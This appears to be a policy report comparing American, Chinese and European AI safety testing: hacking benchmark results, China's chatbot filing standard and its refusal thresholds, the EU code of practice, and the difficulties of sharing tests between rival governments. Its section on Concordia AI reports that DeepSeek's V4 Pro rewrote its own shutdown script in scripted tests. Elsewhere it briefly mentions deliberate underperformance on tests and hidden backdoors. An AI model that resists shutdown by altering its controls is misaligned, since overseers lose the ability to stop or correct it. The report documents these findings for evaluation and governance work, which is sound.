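| Qwen3-max | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.190 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.166 |
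| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.161 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Grok-4 | 0.060 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |

The published results are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues write that no model succeeded in any firewall task, but their table gives Claude, GPT-5.2 and a Chinese model, MiniMax-M2.1, credit for one in three. If the text is right, Claude's total falls to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's to 0.21, not far above Qwen3-max's. The published scoring rule does not fit the table either. Five pass-or-fail tasks cannot produce a score of 0.067, so the laboratory probably gave partial credit. Another institute could not calculate the same totals from that rule.

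Grok-4's score is surprisingly low for an American frontier model. The model might be bad at hacking, or it might have refused the tasks or worked badly with the laboratory's agent software. An institute would need the logs to find out which.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes it as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform tracks hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Regular testing of many developers' models can reveal trends that don't appear in a report on a single model.

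According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the platform's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July and announced in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Because the rise followed a new version, it may partly reflect new tests or a new formula rather than changes in the models. Running an old model through both versions would separate the two effects.

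In November Concordia published a separate assessment of V4 Pro 0813, an August version of DeepSeek's model. The assessment covered the platform's four types of risk, plus harmful manipulation. Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig* (2026), an AI-written summary in Swedish, reports that Concordia judged the model's dangerous capabilities to be below those of the leading closed and open models in all five areas.

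The assessment drew most attention for testing whether the model would let its operators switch it off. V4 Pro rewrote its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Concordia's researchers stressed that this happened in scripted tests, not in real use (Faisal, *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, 2026).

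The difference between 40% and 12% shows how much a result can depend on whether evaluators test the weights or the service. CAISI tests the bare weights of Chinese models, which corresponds to the 40%. DeepSeek has also started to treat the two separately. Under a policy it published on 3 December 2026, a model approved for its online service needs another approval before the company releases the weights.

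### The results side by side

CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory both report results for GPT-5.2. Their reports have no Chinese model in common, and the closest matches are different versions from the same family.

| Model family | American result | Chinese result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Overall capability similar to GLM-5.2's | 0.280 on PACEbench, second of ten |
| Kimi K2 | K2 Thinking: 40% on Cybench, 50.5% on CVE-Bench | K2-Instruct-0905: 0.063 on PACEbench, ninth of ten |
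| GLM | GLM-5.2: 39% on CAISI's hacking challenges, 21% on ExploitBench | GLM-4.7: 0.166 on PACEbench, fifth of ten |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 test: about eight months behind the American frontier | August version: below leading models in five risk areas |

CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory both found that the strongest American models were better at hacking than the Chinese ones. Neither could easily have invented this result to benefit its own country, because they interpret it in opposite ways. CAISI labels its hacking scores "higher is better" and treats them as evidence of American leadership, while the Shanghai laboratory treats a high score as a sign of greater risk.

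Their results for Kimi K2 look less alike. K2 Thinking's score on CVE-Bench was about three-quarters of GPT-5's, but K2-Instruct-0905's total on PACEbench was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's. The model version could explain much of this, because only K2 Thinking is a reasoning model, and Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally better at automated attacks. Updates can also make a large difference. In CAISI's own tests, DeepSeek's R1 solved 16.7% of Cybench and the updated R1-0528 solved 35.5%.

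The tasks could also explain it. On PACEbench's single-server tasks, Kimi scored 0.24 against GPT-5.2's 0.41, a much smaller gap than in their total scores. Kimi fell far behind on tasks with several servers, and tasks harder than the single-server ones make up 80% of the total score's weight. Elicitation differed too. The Shanghai laboratory limited agents to 80 or 150 steps and counted a task as solved if one of five attempts worked, while CAISI's recent agent tests mostly set a token budget. The grader is an unlikely cause, because success usually depends only on whether the agent finds the hidden string.

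The version, the tasks and the elicitation all changed at once, so the published scores don't show how much each contributed to the difference. The results for V4 Pro are hardly easier to compare. The American and Chinese findings point in the same direction, but CAISI tested an earlier version and published no shutdown test of it, so there is no American figure to set against Concordia's most striking result.

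Cybench could fill part of the gap, since both CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory have used it, but Liu and colleagues summarize their Cybench results without giving scores. If each side published task-by-task results and settings for the same open-weight model, they would learn more about their differences than from all the comparisons in the table.

### Governments judging their rivals

CAISI's evaluations come from a government that wants its own companies to win. When CAISI published its DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". NIST also asks the center to help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. A Chinese developer could reasonably ask whether CAISI would publish a result that embarrassed the United States.

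CAISI has published several findings that were at least inconvenient for the United States. It found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than its American counterpart on most tests, seven months after reporting the opposite about DeepSeek's V3.1. It also found GLM-5.2 hard to hijack and probably better than every other open-weight model, including American ones. CAISI further guards against bias by committing to benchmarks in advance and reproducing the developer's scores. Keeping PortBench, the hijacking test and the safeguard questions private protects them from leaks, but it also prevents a Chinese institute from checking those results.

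Some Chinese commentators object to the whole approach. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carries a Chinese magazine's translation of an American think tank's report on the dangers of Chinese AI. The editors say the report reflects "adversarial" thinking and does not represent objective facts. They are criticizing the think tank, not CAISI, but their objection would also apply to any test meant to show that a rival's products are a threat.

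The same think tank wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release. That deadline would probably make the results less reliable. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment a month after the model's release, and the Kimi K3 assessment took a week even though it covered only hacking.

On the Chinese side, the clearest conflict of interest is that DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro 0813. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) says that the fee did not depend on the outcome, that Concordia designed and ran the tests, and that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. The shutdown result supports this, since DeepSeek is unlikely to have wanted it in the news. Concordia also helped the Shanghai laboratory write the risk framework from which DeepSeek's new policy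 takes its red lines. Both the payment and its role in writing the framework give Concordia reasons to avoid finding that DeepSeek has crossed one of those lines.

Better test scores may not satisfy American politicians. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect".

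## How Chinese, European and US rules define harm and who may test for it

Chinese rules require companies to test public chatbots for 31 kinds of harm, none of which is specifically about cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Both are among the four risks that the EU's code of practice tells developers of the most capable models to assess. They are also CAISI's main concern, but American developers don't have to let it test their models. A government may therefore want foreign results on a harm that the other country's rules don't require anyone to test for.

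### China's tests for public services

China's Interim Measures on generative AI have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must assess its safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, explains that this technical document set a clear standard for the assessment.

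The committee then developed it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) gives the full text in English translation. The "T" marks a recommended standard, which companies don't strictly have to follow. But the committee wrote it to support filing, so a company would need a good reason to ignore it. The American researchers who published the translation doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

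The standard groups its 31 risks under five headings. Each company writes its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Heading | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion of the state, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, region of origin, health | 50 |
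| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Invading privacy, defamation, endangering health | 20 |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Gross factual errors or useless answers in, for example, medical services | 20 |

Instructions for making a nerve agent would probably count as "other content prohibited by laws", a catch-all category under the first heading. But a company could fill that category with questions on other topics and never test for nerve agents.

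#### Pass rates

Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank and check the model's answers by hand. They draw at least 1,000 more, and software checks those answers using keywords or a classification model. At least 90% of the answers in each check must be free of all 31 risks. Both checks apply to the model's output before any other software has altered it.

A model could do well on this test by refusing everything, so the standard adds two more question banks, one of questions the model must refuse and one of questions it must not refuse. Each bank has at least 500 questions, and assessors draw at least 300 from each. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

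The second bank must include questions about China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot avoid every sensitive subject. TC260-003 also told companies to guide their models towards "positive" content. Together, these rules reward a model that discusses Chinese politics in an approved way.

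The 90% requirement is in the main text of the 2025 standard, while the refusal thresholds appear only in an appendix of reference methods. TC260-003 had the same figures, but under the newer standard the banks should also cover every language and type of output the service offers, such as images or audio.

#### Why two Chinese passes may not be comparable

Because companies write their own questions, two companies could test the same model and get different pass rates. The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, which leaves 870 of the 2,000 for a company to distribute as it likes. One company could have 400 questions on socialist core values (20% of its bank) and another 1,270 (63.5%).

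Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 80% of the questions on socialist core values and 98% of the rest. It would score about 94% with the first question bank and pass, but about 87% with the second and fail. Companies must also update their banks at least once a month, so even one company's results from March and September may not be comparable.

A model can also pass by chance. One that would refuse 93% of all the questions in the must-refuse bank falls short of the required 95%, but it has about a one in ten chance of reaching 95% in a random sample of 300. The standard doesn't require a margin of error.

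A foreign institute that has only downloaded the model can't repeat the whole assessment, because it also covers training data. Assessors manually check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of illegal or "unhealthy" information.

#### Filing with the regulator

Under TC260-003, the company submits its assessment report when it files the service. It can do the assessment itself or hire a third party, and the document doesn't specify who qualifies as a third party. The report marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, with evidence. If the company assessed itself, the report needs the signatures of its legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the person responsible for the legal part of the assessment.

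Local CAC offices handle the applications and test the models with their own questions. A "filing" therefore works more like a licence than a formality. A foreign government that accepted a Chinese filing as proof of safety would be relying on the company's tests and an official's judgement without seeing the questions or the answers.

### What China's governance framework adds

TC260-003 had one sentence on the dangers that most concern Western institutes. Companies were to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. TC260-003 set no test for any of these, and the requirements in the 2025 standard omit the sentence.

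China covers these dangers in a separate, non-binding document. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) warns that AI could automate cyberattacks and make it much easier for non-experts to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also describes a future loss of control, in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize power from humans. The framework lists threats to "ideological security" alongside these risks.

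Version 2.0 of the framework followed in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. The framework warns that criminals could retrain such a model for malicious purposes, and that the model's flaws could spread to every product built on it. It also warns that terrorists could obtain knowledge about weapons through AI systems that retrieve documents. To prevent loss of control, it recommends human decision-making at critical stages and "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

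Version 2.0 also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. An evaluator would still need test items and a pass mark to turn these grades into a result that others could check.

The framework could lead to binding tests. TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards within four months of version 1.0, and rules on labelling AI-generated content were in force by the time version 2.0 came out. But Sheehan and Singer point out that political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far, and they expect it to remain central.

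A third version came out in September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 wrote it with research institutes and companies, under CAC's guidance. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns of automated, large-scale cyberattacks and of AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. The framework also has a new appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. The Chinese government's stated concerns are therefore moving closer to those of Western institutes, but the tests it requires for filing still focus on content.

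### The EU's four systemic risks

The EU regulates the most capable general-purpose models separately from the products built on them. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks, wherever the company is based. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

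The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. They can decline to sign it, but must then satisfy the Commission in some other way. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) summarises how signatories decide what to test for. They follow a set process to look for risks that their particular model might pose, and they always include four:

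- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including making such weapons much easier to obtain or use
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

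Some companies have copied these categories into their own rules. One developer's safety framework, on the website of the American evaluation group METR (2025), lists the same four.

#### Validity and reproducibility

Appendix 3 of the EU's code requires evaluations to have internal and external validity, and to be reproducible with the same data, code and conditions. Evaluators should try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, and should guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. These requirements are stricter than anything in the Chinese standard, but leave much more to the evaluator's judgement. The Chinese standard fixes sample sizes and pass rates, while the EU's code lets each company choose its tests and propose how much risk is acceptable.

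Two companies could therefore both meet the reproducibility requirement with different tests of biological risk, and nobody could compare their results without linking the tests.

#### Who may test

The code generally requires outside evaluators as well as the company's own, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The evaluators need expertise and good information security, but they don't have to be European.

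The AI Office can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself, for example if the developer's information is insufficient. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can order the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

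Article 39 of the AI Act, which seems the obvious way to recognise foreign tests, is part of the rules on high-risk systems, such as some medical devices and systems for identifying people. It lets testing bodies in other countries work under the Act if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet the Act's requirements or equivalent ones. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment taking effect that month had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

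Even after those dates, Article 39 will not cover tests of whether a general-purpose model can help with weapons or hacking. The Act relies on the developer and the AI Office for those tests, instead of authorised testing bodies. The easier route for a foreign result is for a company to include a test by CAISI or a Chinese laboratory in its report to the AI Office, which would decide how much weight to give it. This needs no trade agreement, but the AI Office would not have to accept the result.

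### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US federal government has no equivalent of China's filing or the EU's duty to evaluate, only CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers.

The most specific federal procedure covers hacking. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House completed a framework in August for measuring whether the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. President Trump had ordered it on 2 June. The tests are meant to happen before a model's wider release, but the government can only invite companies to take part. The administration had still not published the framework in September, so foreign institutes cannot tell whether their own hacking tests measure the same thing.

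CAISI faces few legal obstacles to using foreign results, because testing is voluntary and no statute specifies which laboratories it may rely on. But this also means the US has no compulsory test that a foreign result could replace.

### The harms side by side

The table compares these rules with AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that sorts harmful requests into 12 categories. A harm is "shared" if at least two of the governments describe it in similar terms and none treats it as acceptable.

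| Group | Harm | China | EU | US | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Governance framework; no specific filing test | Named in the code | CAISI tests chemical and biological risks | Indiscriminate weapons |
| Shared | Cyberattacks | Governance framework; no specific filing test | Named in the code | CAISI tests; voluntary framework | Part of non-violent crimes |
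| Shared | Loss of control | Governance framework; no filing test | Named in the code | Outside CAISI's main areas | None |
| Local law | Privacy | Filing test | Data protection law | Mainly state and sector laws | Privacy |
| Local law | Copyright | Filing test | Separate chapter of the code | Copyright law | Intellectual property |
| Local law | Defamation | Filing test | National laws | Mainly state laws | Defamation |
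| Local law | Discrimination and hate | Nine risks in the filing test | EU and national laws | Anti-discrimination laws; most hateful speech is legal | Hate |
| Opposed | Political content | Eight risks under socialist core values, though some are not political | No general test of political views | CAISI has tested for Chinese party narratives | No general category |

The columns describe different kinds of test. The Chinese filing test checks whether a service produces forbidden content, while the European and American tests in the first two rows mainly measure what a model can do. Sexual content would fit with the European and American tests and self-harm is closer to the Chinese one, but neither is central to the dispute over recognition.

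### Weapons, hacking and loss of control

The definitions in the first group are close. China's framework covers AI that makes it much easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" weapons, and the EU's code covers AI that significantly lowers the barriers for malicious people. Evaluators could study both with the same experiment, in which some volunteers plan a harmless substitute for a dangerous procedure with a model's help and others plan it without the model.

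Hacking tests are even easier to compare, because they can be scored by whether the agent breaks into the test server, which doesn't depend on any country's law. If institutes in China, Europe and the United States used the same model, tasks and settings, a Chinese score would be as meaningful in Europe as in China.

China and the EU both name loss of control as a risk, but it is outside CAISI's main areas. An agreed test of whether a model resists being switched off might therefore interest Chinese and European officials more than American ones. But it would be harder to standardise than a hacking test. In Concordia AI's shutdown experiment, the result depended heavily on whether DeepSeek's guardrails were on.

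Chinese and foreign experts have also agreed on much of this in a personal capacity. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), with contributors from CAICT, Chinese AI companies and the University of Cambridge, lists deception, self-replication and loss of control among catastrophic risks. It calls for coordinated evaluations that produce comparable evidence, and for pre-release tests for dangerous abilities. The report doesn't cover military uses or represent any government's position.

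Governments could recognise one another's scores in this group and still set their own limits, as they do with shared chemical tests. The main obstacle is that the Chinese filing process doesn't produce these scores. China's framework recommends keeping sensitive material on weapons out of the training data, but a company that follows this advice has only shown what it removed. The model might still be able to work out the missing steps or find them with a search tool. A Chinese filing certificate should therefore not count as evidence in this group, however well the company did. A foreign institute would have to get usable results from bodies such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose tests of dangerous abilities are separate from filing.

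### Privacy, copyright and other local laws

All three sides have rules against invading privacy, but a request that breaks the law in one place may be legal in another. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to collect everything on the web about a named private person, including an old court case. European data protection law covers personal data even if it is already public, while California's privacy law generally exempts publicly available information. A model's "privacy" score would therefore depend on both its behaviour and the grader's legal system.

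Copyright has the same problem, as the Network's institutes found with *The Waste Land*. Defamation law differs even more. Insulting the memory of heroes and martyrs can be a crime in China, while in the United States people generally can't sue for defamation of the dead. Western countries also differ from one another. Germany and France ban Holocaust denial, but the American constitution protects it in most circumstances.

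Institutes could still share much of the work in this group by running tests separately from grading them. For example, they might agree on 300 privacy requests and find that 200 of them, such as requests for a stranger's medical records, get the same verdict under all three legal systems. One laboratory would run all 300 and store the answers. The institutes could compare scores on the 200 directly, and each would grade the other 100 under its own law.

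A model that handled 190 of the 200 common requests properly would get a common score of 95%. On the other 100, it might get 90 right under American law, 70 under European law and 80 under Chinese law. Its overall scores would then be 93%, 87% and 90%, and readers could see that the gaps came from the law and not from the model or the laboratory. If only the overall scores were reported, they would look like a disagreement about how the model behaves.

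Recognition could then cover the stored answers and the common score, while each country kept control of its legal verdict. The institutes would first have to check that their graders agreed on the 200, because the joint tests found large differences between graders even where the standard was supposed to be the same. Lawyers would also need to review the items regularly. Copyright expires and courts change how they interpret the law, so a request could move out of the common set even if its wording stayed the same.

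This arrangement would save less work than sharing the results of hacking tests, since legal grading is often the slow part of a privacy test. But it would be less misleading than accepting a foreign pass for "privacy" just because both countries use the same word.

### Political content

Political content is different because a correct answer in one country's test can be wrong in another's. The Chinese standard counts incitement to separatism or subversion as a risk. If someone asks a model to write a speech for Taiwanese independence, a Chinese assessor would probably want it to refuse. An American evaluator testing for censorship would count that refusal as a failure.

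Suppose a Chinese and an American evaluator use the same 300 requests, and a model refuses 288 of them. It scores 96% on the Chinese test, which rewards refusals, and passes. It scores 4% on an American test that rewards answering. The two scores always add up to 100%, so either government can calculate one exactly from the other. Yet neither could accept the other's verdict, because the tests reward opposite behavior.

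Scores are harder to compare on requests that a model must answer. The Chinese standard requires models to answer most questions about China's political system and history, and its graders look for content that harms the national image or spreads "false and harmful information". An answer that repeats the official account would probably pass, but CAISI's test of political narratives could mark it as misleading. Other answers could satisfy both graders or neither, so a model's score on one test does not determine its score on the other.

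The US government also has requirements for political content. An executive order from July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order applies only to government purchases, so it restricts developers much less than the Chinese rules do. But a Chinese official could fairly point out that deciding which answers are neutral is also a political judgement.

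The EU's category of harmful manipulation partly overlaps with what China's framework calls "cognitive warfare" and what CAISI's instructions call "malign foreign influence". The overlap is mostly in the method, so evaluators could measure how far a model shifts people's opinions on a neutral subject, such as which of two invented products is better, and all three sides could use the result. They would disagree about a test of whether the model spreads propaganda, because each government defines propaganda differently.

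Countries with different rules could in theory sign a trade agreement that lets a laboratory in one country test against the other's rules, as has worked for radio equipment. But CAISI is unlikely to certify that a chatbot adequately protects China's national image, and a Chinese state laboratory is unlikely to certify that one speaks freely about Taiwan. Governments would do better to leave judgements about political content out of any agreement and, at most, exchange the models' answers.

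#### Keeping the political results separate

Political content is hard to leave out because the Chinese pass rate combines all 31 risks. If a model scores 91%, its failures might be mainly on political questions or mainly on privacy, and the difference would matter a great deal to a foreign regulator.

The company could publish a score for each risk, but the samples may be too small. If a bank has 2,000 questions and only the minimum of 50 on one risk, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. With a score near 90%, the margin of error on 25 questions is about ±12 percentage points. For risks where the minimum is 20 questions, a bank with only that many would have about 10 in the sample. To get useful scores for privacy or copyright, the company would need to test many more questions on each.

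Political rules can also interfere with recognition in the first two groups, because developers may release different versions of a model in different countries. A company might train its Chinese version to refuse more political requests, or put a stricter filter in front of it. The extra training could also change how the model responds to requests about weapons, so a refusal score from China might not apply to the version sold in Europe. Capability tests would be less affected if the versions shared the same weights and the institutes ran those weights without the filters. If the company had retrained the weights for China, the institutes would have to test both versions.

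## What governments will share: models, test items and results

Even when two governments agree on what counts as a dangerous hacking ability, neither can check the other's score without seeing how the other produced it. That requires access to at least some of the test items, the model's answers and the model itself, and a government has good reasons to keep all of these from a rival. So far, governments have been much more willing to promise to share warnings, methods and harmless results.

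### The sharing dilemma

Suppose an American institute reports that a model solved 30 of 100 unpublished biology tasks that could help someone make a weapon, and a Chinese institute doubts the result. The table shows what the Americans might send and what each would let the Chinese institute check.

| What the institute sends | What its partner can check | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| The score and a summary of the method | Whether the margin of error fits the number of tasks | Roughly what the model can do |
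| The prompts and agent software | Whether the elicitation was competent | Techniques that also make other models more capable |
| The model's answers and the logs | Grading, cut-off answers and broken tasks | Many of the tasks, and any dangerous answers |
| The tasks and marking scheme | How other models score on the same test | What the evaluators know, and material to train on |
| The model's weights | With the rest, the whole result | The model |

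The harm from a leaked test depends on its subject. A developer that obtains a maths test can train a model on the answers, which spoils the test but hurts nobody. The marking scheme for a weapons test has to contain correct answers, so it is partly a set of instructions. Hacking tasks modelled on a country's power grid would show an attacker where the grid is weak.

Keeping some items in reserve would help to detect leaks here too. An institute might split 400 tasks at random, give its partner 200 and keep the other 200 secret. If a new model solved 60% of the shared tasks a year later but only 45% of the secret ones, the 15-point gap would exceed the 95% margin of error of about ±10 points, and the institute could retire the shared half. Splitting doesn't help when the content is dangerous, because even one leaked task could cause harm.

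### Topics that rivals could work on together

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four ways joint safety work could backfire. It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It could help a rival catch up. It could expose secrets about other technology, such as the defences of a country's computer networks. And it could give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

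They conclude that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on common procedures and ways of verifying claims about AI systems than on evaluations or shared infrastructure. A common procedure reveals little because it mostly records what everyone already knows, although governments do use standards bodies to promote their own interests. Verification can be limited to a claim that one side has already made. This is comparable to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

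Evaluations are harder to share, mainly because an evaluator who explains how to elicit a model's best performance also shows others how to improve their models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A numerical test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability track their progress. If the two sides test a model together, each may need privileged access to the other's systems.

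Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries benefited, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. A good hacking evaluation is much harder to share safely, because attackers would want the same prompts and tools that reveal a model's hacking ability.

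Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals protect their secrets by choosing less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. These subjects suit China and the United States poorly, because their tests of political content can count opposite answers as correct. The two countries' definitions are closest on weapons and hacking, where they have the most to hide. That leaves few subjects on which they could agree what to measure and safely show each other how they measure it.

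Some evaluation work could still be shared. Testing in many languages needs expertise from many countries. Researchers could also work together on detecting whether a model has trained on a test, or on general testing software. The Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses Inspect, Britain's testing software. Bucknall and colleagues also think it less risky to evaluate the systems that monitor and control AI than to evaluate the models directly. This might include testing whether an operator can shut down an agent, which would need no weapons secrets.

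These rankings are the judgement of researchers at Western universities and think tanks, and Chinese officials might rank the risks differently. They could well consider verification more intrusive than swapping test questions, for instance, because it could mean letting in foreign inspectors who might learn about a data centre's hardware and security.

#### Checking a result without seeing the test

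Bucknall and colleagues describe two technical methods that might ease the dilemma. Verifiable audits let an outsider confirm that a reported result is accurate, and there are early demonstrations of secure environments that keep test data private. In principle, one institute could supply the test items and another the model, and both would get the score without seeing what the other supplied.

Both sides would have to trust the equipment, and a rival that helped to design it could hide a flaw and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying people to find flaws. That works better for software than for chips, and Chinese regulators have already accused Nvidia of putting backdoors in its chips. A proof that the test ran correctly also wouldn't show that the evaluators used good prompts.

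### Access to models

Even close allies can't count on getting models. The Trump administration had asked American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute before release. It has since withdrawn the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October, relayed by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the administration nor the companies immediately commented, and it is unclear why the administration made the request or how many models Britain missed.

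Early access matters because an institute that has to wait for a model's release will learn of any danger only when the public can already use the model. It may also have to test the public version with the developer's filters on. Britain regained early access through a change in US policy, so another change could end it. An agreement to recognise British results on American models would be of little use if Britain could not get the models in time.

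Chinese evaluators have even less access. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from mainland China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by Chinese firms from using its services, wherever they operate. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has nevertheless published scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so the restrictions evidently don't prevent every test. But two governments could hardly base a formal comparison on access that the developer forbids.

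China and the United States are suspicious of each other's AI models. According to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then stopped its staff using the model. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese open-weight models, and they suspect Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An American developer might therefore object to sharing even the stored answers from a safety test, although a few thousand answers would probably be of little use for copying a model.

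#### Export controls

American chip controls affect the equipment that Chinese evaluators can use. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before then, a Chinese evaluator wanting to match an American set-up could have tried renting Nvidia chips abroad. Small rentals might still be possible, because running a test takes far less computing power than training a model, but a cautious data centre could refuse them.

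China may soon restrict exports as well. In October it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already released as open source is exempt.

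If the final rules resemble the draft, foreign institutes could keep testing the Chinese open-weight models they have already downloaded. They might need a Chinese licence to receive a restricted model that its developer had not released. They could instead test that model through the developer's own service without a licence, but the developer could then record every test item.

### The Paris Declaration

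Some governments have promised to publish more. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), which covers testing, accountability and incident reporting. The signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, so that readers can compare them, and to create a public repository that could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and results. They also want common technical standards and see a role for the Network in making methods and results more comparable.

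The governments that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States, China and the EU did not sign, although three EU countries did. Only four of the Network's ten members signed.

The companies that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Three of the main American developers have accepted commitments that their own government has not. Google, Meta and all the Chinese developers did not sign. The signatories agreed to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable room to refuse.

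A standard format would help with some of the problems in earlier comparisons by requiring every report to give the exact model version, the number of runs and the token limit. Readers could then at least see why two scores might differ. But two institutes could use the same format to report quite different tests, and their scores would be no more comparable than before.

The exception for sensitive findings is probably the bigger weakness. The declaration doesn't define "sensitive", so each signatory can presumably decide for itself. Suppose an institute tests a model for ten dangerous abilities, gets eight reassuring results and two alarming ones, and withholds those two. Every published result would be accurate, but the public record would make the model look safer than it is. The institute could reduce this problem by listing all ten tests in advance and marking the two results as withheld.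 A foreign government would then know what to ask about through a confidential channel.

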